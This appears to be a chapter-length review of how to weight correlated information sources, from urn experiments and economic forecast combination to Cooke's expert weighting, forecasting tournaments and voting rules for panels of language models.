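In Enke and Zimmermann's task, someone who ignores the overlap gives one signal too much weight. A shared error can also reverse what a set of signals means, as with the unanimous witnesses in Gunn and colleagues' police line-ups. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in an article also called *Too Good to Be True*, tested whether people recognize such reversals.

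Participants had to decide whether an urn was red or blue, each being equally likely, after seeing three balls. Normally each ball matched the urn's colour with probability 0.6. In the misleading version, if the urn was red, there was a 50% chance that all three balls would be blue. The participants knew the rules. Fehrler and colleagues' 2020 analysis plan gives the best decision for each case:

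| Blue balls seen | Independent signals | Chance of being right | Misleading version | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blue | 77% | Red | 71% |
| 2 | Blue | 60% | Blue | 75% |
| 1 | Red | 60% | Blue | 57% |
| 0 | Red | 77% | Red | 63% |

In the misleading version, someone who follows these rules will be right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the 64.8% possible with independent signals. Following the majority colour gives the right answer only 48.6% of the time, which is worse than chance.

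Fehrler and colleagues planned to have 400 people decide alone and 1,500 in groups of three, with six rounds each and no feedback between rounds. They found that performance was poor overall and that individuals and groups differed only slightly in accuracy.

The misleading signals did have one good effect, which was to make members of some groups more honest than with independent signals. In these groups, two members earned more for correctly choosing one colour than the other, while the third had no favourite. This fits game theory, which predicts that with independent signals the neutral member will conceal or randomize their report, because the other two might use it to support their favourite. When signals may mislead, there is another situation in which the neutral member's report can decide the outcome, so honesty becomes a workable strategy.

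### Trust after a surprising claim

In these tasks the experimenters fixed the quality of the signals. Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge a source by how plausible its claims are. Collins and colleagues tested this with short scenarios in which either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended a remedy for a severe cough. The remedy was either lots to drink, which people expected, or valium, which they didn't.

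In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing claims were, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after learning the source. In another, 131 people rated the sources. People trusted a source less after an unexpected claim and more after an expected one, and they gave more weight to claims from reliable sources. A later experiment did not mention reliability and tested whether a source's first claim affected how people received its second. Collins and colleagues conclude that people revise their trust in a source without being asked to think about it.

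When several independent sources make the same surprising claim, trust in the first source should fall after its own report and then rise as the others agree. Suppose, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, that a claim is initially 30% likely, each source has a 50% chance of being perfectly reliable, and an unreliable source affirms the claim 90% of the time, whether or not it is true. Trust in the first source drops from 50% to 25% when it affirms the claim, then rises to 35% after a second source agrees and 42% after a third.

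Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, measured how 100 people recruited online changed their trust in experts after reading their predictions. Participants read that three economists in turn predicted a stock market crash, which participants had considered 29% likely on average. The first prediction made them think a crash more likely but lowered their trust in the economist who made it. That trust rose again as the other two economists agreed. When three biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants had considered 77% likely, average trust in the first biologist rose only from 0.73 to 0.78, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

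The participants then learned that all three experts had attended the same school and used the same models, and their trust in the experts fell again. If the school has a bad reputation, the drop could be just a reaction to poor training. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) provides a better test, because the shared background in its second experiment could have been good or bad. People again adjusted in the direction the model predicts.

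This looks more sophisticated than the double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, but participants learned of the connection directly from the scenarios and didn't have to undo any averaging. The scenarios also had no correct answers, so the results could show that people's trust moved in the direction a Bayesian model predicts, but not that it became more accurate. Hahn and colleagues' simulations give reason to doubt that it did.

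## Track records of economic forecasters and expert panels

Unlike the scenarios in those last experiments, economic forecasts can eventually be checked against published figures. A few surveys have kept individual forecasts since the 1960s, so anyone combining these forecasts can estimate weights from the forecasters' track records and then check whether the weights improved the combined forecast.

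Bates and Granger proposed combining forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), which Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, describes as often considered the seminal article in the field. Their example used two statistical models that forecast monthly airline passenger miles for 1953. The models had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the plain average of their forecasts had an error of 150.0. The best weights in hindsight, 47.5% and 52.5%, would have lowered that only to 149.9.

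Later researchers kept finding that weights estimated from past errors did worse than the plain average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Equal weights are among the possible choices, so ideal weights can never do worse than them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) cites a 2013 study of the European Central Bank's survey, in which only a few methods beat the average, and a 2015 review, covering 32 papers, which concluded that complexity usually harms accuracy. Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, appears to use simple averages.

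### The cost of estimating weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. Let $V(w)$ be the error variance when an agent gives a fixed weight $w$ to one unbiased forecast $y_1$ and $1-w$ to another, $y_2$. If the agent uses an estimated weight $\hat w$ that averages $\bar w$ and is independent of the current forecasts, the variance becomes

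$$V(\bar w)+\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\,\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

Equal weights avoid the second term. If the estimated weight is correlated with the gap between the forecasts, the combined forecast is also biased, even when both original forecasts are unbiased.

Suppose two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the better forecaster is 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.871, compared with 0.910 for equal weights. That advantage disappears once the estimated weight is typically off by more than 0.18. An agent that estimates the weight by regression needs about 22 past periods to reach that precision.

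Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations between forecasters' errors and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of its mean squared error. In this example, such weights would achieve about three quarters of the possible gain if the agent knew the true mean squared errors, and estimating them adds much less noise than estimating the correlation too. If errors are normally distributed, the estimated weights beat equal weights after roughly eight periods. Estimating the correlation as well is worthwhile only after about seventy periods.

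### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if ideal weights have little to offer in the first place. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, therefore ask how large the gain could be. In their model, an outcome equals the best possible forecast plus a shock that nobody could foresee, and each forecaster reports the best possible forecast plus some noise. Let $L$ be the expected squared error. With $m$ forecasters and $T$ past periods, estimated weights beat the average only if

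$$\frac{L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{ideal}}}{L_{\text{ideal}}}>\frac{m-1}{T}.$$

The numerator on the right is $m-1$ because the weights add up to 1, so only $m-1$ of them have to be estimated. With three forecasters and 40 periods, the penalty is 2/40, or 5%. This is the best case for estimation because it assumes the forecasters' variances and correlations never change.

Unforeseeable shocks raise the penalty from estimating weights but not the gain from ideal weights. If a shock with a variance of 1 adds to both forecasters' errors in the earlier example, ideal weights still lower the squared error by 0.039, but the agent needs about 48 past periods instead of 22 for the gain to exceed the penalty.

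Elliott and Liao compared fitted weights with a simple average, using real GDP forecasts from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They took every group of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common, which gave 6,648 triplets. Weights fitted to past data necessarily beat the average on that data, but out of sample the average did better in about half of the triplets.

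The 6,648 triplets are not independent tests, because many of them share the same forecasters and quarters. Still, the result is close to chance, even though the forecasters in every triplet had at least ten years of quarterly forecasts in common.

The survey also shows why estimated weights have little advantage over a simple average. Every pair of forecasters had positively correlated errors, most of them strongly correlated, and the two members of a pair were usually about equally accurate. Suppose three forecasters share an error with a variance of 0.8 and also have independent errors with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Weights that add up to 1 leave the shared error unchanged and can reduce only the independent errors. The simple average has an expected squared error of 0.867, which is 1.4% higher than the 0.855 achieved with ideal weights. An agent would need about 141 quarters of data,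 or 35 years, before its estimated weights could be expected to beat the average. Without the shared error, the difference would be 22% and nine quarters would be enough.

The real correlations may be somewhat lower than Elliott and Liao's estimates, because the two had to estimate the best possible forecast with a simple statistical model. Any mistake in that estimate counts as an error that all forecasters share. *From Many Models, One* (2025) also notes that their analysis assumes unbiased forecasts.

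An agent has to predict the shared error to reduce it. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, use the same airline data and find that the average forecast tended to miss in the same direction from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging achieved.

In the US survey, the same correction reduced typical errors in forecasts one quarter ahead by about 15% for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, excluding the pandemic years. But it relied on the latest error, which a forecaster would not yet know when making the next forecast. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that forecasters could already have calculated, the gain over the whole period fell to 1% for unemployment and to nothing for the other two.

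### Averaging fewer forecasters

Elliott and Liao also studied when averaging does worst. They assumed that all forecasters are equally accurate, that no two have negatively correlated errors and that no ideal weight is negative. In the worst case, some forecasters make independent errors and the rest are near-copies of one another. Each near-copy in effect reports the average of the independent forecasts plus some extra noise, so it adds nothing. The ideal weights are therefore zero for the near-copies and equal for the others.

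This suggests a simpler method than estimating every weight. An agent can calculate how accurate the average of each possible subset of forecasters would have been in the past, then use the most accurate subset. Elliott and Liao simulated this method for seven forecasters with 100 past periods. The table gives mean squared errors, each of which includes 1.000 from unforeseeable shocks.

| Forecasters | Ideal weights | Average of all | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
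|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent, five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.715 | 1.596 | 1.528 |
| Six independent, one that adds nothing | 1.167 | 1.183 | 1.242 | 1.232 |
| Random correlations, no negative ideal weights | 1.404 | 1.427 | 1.495 | 1.464 |
| Random correlations, negative ideal weights possible | 1.313 | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.465 |

Choosing a subset works very well when most of the panel is redundant. It slightly reduces accuracy when every forecaster is worth keeping, because the search sometimes drops a useful one by chance. The last row shows how much the case for averaging depends on the assumption about negative weights. Estimated weights do better than averaging when some forecasters, like the less accurate thermometer in the earlier example, are useful mainly for correcting the errors of others.

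Estimating weights adds more error when the panel is larger. Lee and Lee combined 119 statistical forecasts of US economic series, each based on a single predictor, using 480 months to estimate the weights and 120 to test them. Elliott and Liao's formula predicts that estimating the weights would raise squared error by 118/480, or about 25%. The squared errors of ordinary regression weights were between 14% and 106% higher than those of the simple average, and more than 25% higher in 13 of 15 comparisons.

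Lee and Lee did better with methods that start from the average and move away from it cautiously. For forecasts one month ahead, one of these methods, which adjusts the weights in thousands of tiny steps, cut the squared error by 12% to 13% for unemployment and two measures of inflation. At three months, the gains for inflation disappeared and the gain for unemployment shrank to 5%. Few human forecasters could supply the forty years of unbroken records on which these weights were based.

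### Cooke's classical model

Experts on volcanoes or ice sheets may never learn whether their forecasts were right. In Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, analysts give these experts a track record by asking them extra questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* describes how the World Health Organization used the model to estimate which foods cause foodborne disease.

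For each of these seed questions, an expert usually gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. If these judgements are accurate, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the four ranges that the values mark out. Let $p_k$ be these expected shares and $s_k$ the actual shares over $N$ questions. The analyst calculates

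$$2N\sum_k s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a value at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

An expert's weight before rescaling is their calibration score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a twofold difference in informativeness very noticeable, while calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds. Calibration therefore has much more influence on the weights. For three equally informative experts who each answer ten seed questions, the weights would be as follows.

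| True answers in each range, lowest to highest | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 84.2% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 15.5% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 0.3% |

The two experts' ranges should each miss the truth 10% of the time. The last expert's ranges missed it on six of ten questions and the second expert's on four, a difference that changes the weight by a factor of more than fifty.

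The full model also gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgement its best score on the seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts. Three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and the model typically gave nearly all the weight to one or two people.

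### Testing the classical model on new questions

In 2008, Cooke and Goossens reported that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same questions used to set them and judged the results by the same formula that determines the weights, both of which favour performance weighting.

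Later tests set the weights on some of the seed questions and checked them on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, a defence by users of the model, treats the results as clear support for performance weights.

Colson and Cooke ran a similar test on 33 newer studies in 2017, setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, again measured by the product of calibration and informativeness. On the test questions, they were less well calibrated than equal weights but about twice as informative. Whether they are better therefore depends on how much calibration a decision-maker will give up for narrower ranges, and multiplying the two scores is only one way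 to make that trade-off.

Other critics object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a proper rule, the logarithmic score, to test methods on the Delft studies, the database Cooke and Goossens had used. It left out one question at a time and found that a Bayesian method beat single experts, equal weights and the classical model in most cases. The Bayesian method's advantage was smallest over the classical model, which is indirect evidence that Cooke's weights do better than equal ones.

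Another problem is that the 45 studies had few seed questions, between 7 and 21 each, with a median of 10. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

Seed questions may also overlap. One study of political violence had 21, eight of which were about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would make an expert wrong on many of these eight at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carry as much information as about 11 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions give 8 to 15. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, but the classical model gave one of them 98% of the weight.

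Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, two or four of them badly calibrated, using 20 seed questions. The panels' combined judgements on new questions were scored with a proper scoring rule. Weighting experts by performance without a cut-off gave errors 13% to 19% lower than weighting them equally, but using the optimized cut-off removed most of that gain. Correcting for overlapping questions made the scores fairer to well-calibrated experts but did not make the combined judgements more accurate.

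So a short record can be enough to reduce the influence of clearly overconfident experts, even if it is too short to identify the best one. The real studies can't confirm this directly, because nobody knows the answers to most of the questions the panels met to discuss.

### Selected crowds and contribution weights

Ranking forecasters takes less information than estimating exact weights. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, proposed ranking people by an indicator of ability, such as the accuracy of several recent judgements, and averaging the judgements of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, these small crowds were accurate across a wide range of conditions. Relying on the single best judge worked well in some conditions and poorly in others, as did averaging everyone's judgements.

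The average of five forecasters can be more accurate than the average of a full panel of twenty if the other fifteen are much less accurate or make correlated errors. If all errors are independent and the top five forecasters are equally good, dropping the other fifteen improves the average only if their typical errors are more than 2.2 times as large as those of the top five. But if all twenty are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, and fifteen of them have errors that correlate at 0.5 with one another, the average of the five independent forecasters has an error variance of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the whole panel. A ranking by individual accuracy couldn't identify those five, because all twenty would have similar records.

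Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure each person's effect on the crowd's score. They calculate the score on each past question with and without that person, and the average difference is the person's contribution. They then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others by their contributions.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 110, 110 and 88. Their average is 102.7, with a squared error of 7.1. Without the third person, the average would be 110 and the squared error 100, so that person contributes 92.9. Without one of the others, the average would be 99 and the squared error 1, so each of them contributes −6.1. Only the third person, whose estimate is the least accurate, makes a positive contribution.

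In the same example, dropping both negative contributors would leave only the estimate of 88, with a squared error of 144. Each of the two increases the error only when the other is present. Averaging over many questions makes this problem less likely, but an agent should also check the effect of removing several sources together.

Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. The weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy, and they also worked on economic forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. The puzzle therefore has exceptions, and a weighted average of economists' forecasts can beat a simple one.

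Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose weighting forecasters by their current forecasts as well as their past accuracy. An agent can compare current forecasts without waiting for outcomes.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments supply the long records that economic surveys lack. A US intelligence research agency ran one on world events from 2011 to 2015. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) analysed two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The organizers randomly assigned people to prediction markets, where they traded on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams.

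Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and moved the combined probabilities further from 50%. This last step helps when forecasters have different evidence, as Christensen's two peers might. The comparison with markets tested all three adjustments together, so it doesn't show how much weighting by past accuracy helped on its own.

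Forecasting skill also lasted from one season to the next. The organizers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams (Mellers et al., 2015). They kept their lead the following season, though they would have fallen back towards the average if that lead had been due only to luck. Working in strong teams probably helped them too, so their later scores overstate what an agent could gain just by giving the same people more weight.

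These volunteers resolved more questions in a season than a quarterly survey includes about one variable in 25 years. They also differed widely in skill and effort, whereas professional economists see much the same data and miss the same recessions. If three forecasters have independent errors with typical sizes of 1, 2 and 3, their simple average has more than twice the squared error of an ideally weighted average. For the three who shared most of their error, the simple average's squared error was 1.4% higher. Estimating the weights from 40 past periods adds 5% to the squared error of the weighted average in both cases.

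## Tests of voting rules on panels of language models

Few forecasters answer the same questions for long enough for an agent to weight them dependably, but language models can build a long record in a day. In the simplest tests, each model answers alone and a fixed rule combines the answers.

### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed two voting rules for panels of language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which they first posted in October 2025 and then published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their Optimal Weight rule is the version of the log-odds rule for several options.

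That rule assumes that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options on every question to ensure this. Shuffling spreads mistakes evenly over the letters A to D, but several models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer, wherever it appears. The proof that the rule is best therefore also assumes that the models err independently.

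Optimal Weight normally requires an answer key, but Inverse Surprising Popularity needs only a record of how often the models agree. It adapts a method for human crowds, published by Prelec, Seung and McCoy in 2017, that chooses the answer that is more popular than people expected. Suppose 60% of a crowd say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say that it isn't. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know better expect many people to get it wrong. If the crowd on average expects 76% to say yes, it expects only 24% to say no. Since 40% say no, that answer is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

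Ai and colleagues replace people's expectations with past agreement rates. They argue that strong language models share fewer of the misconceptions that this method corrects in people, so with models it does more harm than good. Their own rule reverses the correction. On two-option questions, both methods reduce to weighted votes. Let $c_j$ be how often model $j$ agrees with another model minus how often it disagrees, averaged over all the other models. The weights are then

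$$\text{surprisingly popular: } 1-c_j,\qquad \text{inverse: } 1+c_j.$$

In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess. The perfect models always agree with each other and agree with the guessers half the time, so their $c_j$ is 1/3, while the guessers' is 0. On a quarter of questions, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied 2–2. The inverse rule gives the perfect models a combined weight of 8/3 against the guessers' 2, so it always finds the right answer. The original rule gives them 4/3 against 2 and is right 75% of the time. Majority voting with a coin flip for ties is right 87.5% of the time.

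The inverse rule differs only slightly from majority voting. If models agree at least as often as they disagree, all its weights lie between 1 and 2, so one model can never outvote three. With four models and two options, it can differ from majority voting only by settling ties. In the five-source problem, it gives the good sources weights of 1.28 and the weaker ones 1.10, so it always makes the same decision as the majority. Ai and colleagues prove that their rule gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does, but a larger expected lead doesn't always produce more correct decisions.

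In their simulation, four independent models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 answered two-option questions. Majority voting scored 85.1%, the inverse rule 90.5% and Optimal Weight with known accuracies 91.4%. All of these differences come from ties, the roughly 21% of questions on which the models split 2–2.

In tests on real models, Ai and colleagues used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The stronger ones were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). To use Optimal Weight without an answer key, they estimated each model's accuracy from the agreement rates. The four stronger models scored as follows.

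| Task | Questions | Majority | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight, learned | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two responses (UltraFeedback) | 56,380 | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Four-option knowledge questions (MMLU) | 109,820 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting whether a mother will listen to a health message (ARMMAN) | 11,785 | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

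Learned weights beat majority voting on all three tasks, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They also beat the best single model on two of them, though an agent without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison for all sixteen panels with one model per family. One version of learned Optimal Weight beat majority voting in 47 of the 48 tests. The largest gain, 14.2 points, came on the health-message task, from a panel of Phi-4 and three weaker models. The learned rule scored 84.30% there and had the same score in all four panels that included both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, so it was probably using Phi-4's answers alone. Learned weights can therefore help a great deal when a panel contains weak models, by removing their influence on the result.

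### Weights for full answer distributions

A vote does not show how unsure a model was. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, asked each model every question eight times, then added up each answer's share across the models. If two models each choose B five times and A three times, and a third chooses A all eight times, a majority vote selects B. Adding the shares selects A, by 1.75 to 1.25.

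Their October 2026 study used nine small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Five were from the Qwen2.5 series, and the others were Qwen3-0.6B, OLMo-2-1B, Granite-3.3-2B and EuroLLM-1.7B. The models answered 1,440 multiple-choice questions and 120 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Individual accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 75.0%.

The researchers used a version of the Dawid–Skene loop to estimate one reliability per model from agreement between the models on half of the questions. They converted these estimates to log-odds weights and tested the weights on the other half. For comparison, they also calculated the reliabilities using an answer key.

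| What the rule receives | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per model | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Each model's most frequent answer of eight | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| All eight answers as shares | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Keeping the shares added 8.4 points with equal weights, and weighting the models unequally added another 5.5. The learned weights did slightly better than those from the answer key, but the difference is too small to be clear. It could be anywhere from −0.6 to +2.0 points after allowing for refitting both methods on new samples.

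The learned weights also beat the best single model, Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 75.0%. About 80% of that gain came from arithmetic, which made up less than 8% of the questions. On arithmetic, learned weights scored 79.8%, equally weighted shares 78.3% and Qwen2.5-3B about 60%, so most of the gain there came from pooling rather than weighting. With learned weights, the panel beat Qwen2.5-3B by 2.2 points on MMLU and roughly matched it on the two largest sets of questions. A much simpler rule, using OLMo-2-1B for arithmetic and Qwen2.5-3B for everything else, would have scored 76.3% overall.

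The panel's overconfidence is a more serious problem. Its confidence averaged 99.1%, but it was right 76.9% of the time. The confidence calculation treats one model's eight answers as independent evidence and assumes that different models err independently. When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, average confidence fell to 91.7%, which was still far too high. An agent could use such a panel to choose an answer, but it shouldn't use the panel's confidence to decide whether to act on that answer.

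Counting the answers only once also made the method less stable. In 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels, the loop estimated that all three models were worse than guessing and gave them negative weights. Average accuracy in those panels fell to 15.8%. A similar solution exists for the full panel when each model gives one answer. It is right only about 9% of the time, yet it fits the pattern of agreement better than the solution that scores 72.3%. The loop reached the 72.3% solution only because its initial estimate of every model's accuracy was 60%.

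An agent can often detect this failure without an answer key by checking how often the panel chooses the most popular answer. On one split of the data, collapsed panels chose it on 17% of questions, and the other panels on 67%.

Rozza and colleagues also tested the rules from Ai and colleagues on the multiple-choice questions. With one answer per model, majority voting scored 62.3%, the inverse rule 68.9% and the two learned versions of Optimal Weight 71.3% and 71.6%. Their own method scored 72.4%, but its lead over Optimal Weight could be due to chance. All three methods that learn weights from agreement clearly beat majority voting on a panel whose members differed this much.

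### How much the models' errors overlap

Panels of large models have less to gain from unequal weights because their members are closer in ability. The members also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

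Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. In MNLI and SNLI, it decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two responses. For the first three, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli also simulated how the same models would have scored if their errors had been independent.

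| Benchmark | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted majority if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Changing the wording or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap slightly more.

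Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Of the 51 questions that every model missed, 36 were among the third of questions on which the human annotators disagreed most. Ambiguity doesn't explain the errors on RewardBench, which has definite answers and the fewest effective votes.

Other studies of judging tasks found much the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found that six frontier models were worth 1.88 effective votes on RewardBench. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten three-model panels from five smaller judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, while Phi-4 alone scored 89.55%.

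The October 2026 study of Colombian law tested fifteen models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.2, but their majority vote also did worse than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some shared errors had obvious common causes. Two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models hadn't seen. All fifteen models missed two others, where the right option was "both" or "none".

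In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the group "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised rule can recover it. But fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is weak evidence that the group knows the answers. The paper compares the best model with a plain majority vote, which doesn't show how a weighted vote would have done. With log-odds weights based on the models' scores, the six best could have outvoted the other nine.

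### Different developers, similar mistakes

One way to reduce overlap is to choose models from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes a related rule for models that work with both images and text. Each family of models first produces one answer, and then the families vote. This stops a developer with five models on the panel from outvoting three developers with one each. According to the paper's proof sketch, the rule can help when families differ in size and errors overlap more within families than between them.

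In most of these panels, though, errors overlapped almost as much between families as within them. Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Rozza and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time if they came from the same line of models and 44% of the time if they didn't.

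Ability seems to be a better guide than provider to which models will answer alike. In the Colombian study, the strongest models gave the most similar answers, regardless of provider. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but only 0.07 between frontier and open models. The frontier correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult the open models had found each question. The cause is unknown, but a panel made up of the best model from each company may be one of the less varied an agent could choose.

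### Correlations that depend on the true answer

Models that check code may wrongly flag different correct programs but all miss the same subtle bug. Their errors would then be more strongly correlated on bad programs than on good ones. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured error correlations separately for correct and incorrect items in July 2026. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them open, on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions.

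Their model assumes that each language model gives every case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. The correlation $\rho$ is between these hidden scores, so it isn't directly comparable to Kohli's. If each model is right with probability $p$ above one half, the majority's error rate in a very large panel doesn't fall to zero but to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

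where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that level, an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong on about 14% of cases. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times gained almost nothing.

Correlated errors also make requiring unanimous approval much less safe. Suppose five models each approve a quarter of bad cases. If their errors are independent, all five will approve a bad case 0.1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, that rises to about 5%. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a slightly divided vote, as with the witnesses at a biased line-up.

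Li and Hai gave every model an equal vote and varied the threshold, the number of approvals required. They measured the loss from wrong approvals and wrong rejections on new cases from the same benchmarks, and in some tests they penalized one kind of error more heavily. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold to suit the penalties, assuming independent errors, lowered the loss to 52.5, and including the measured correlations between errors lowered it to 50.8. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but more than four fifths of the improvement came from taking the penalties into account.

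### Better weights or different models

Weighted voting can correct a mistake shared by weaker models if stronger models don't make it, because the weights can overrule the majority. Ai and colleagues picked out 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of their four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these, and learned Optimal Weight was still right on only 24.8%. This improvement accounts for about nine tenths of the rule's total gain over majority voting on MMLU.

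Weights can't help when every model is wrong, because a vote can only choose an answer that at least one model gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026), Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model based on the correlations between them. No choice of weights could therefore have raised accuracy above 94.8%. On difficult science questions, the share that every model missed rose to 12.7% when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. With a list, one of them may pick the right option by luck.

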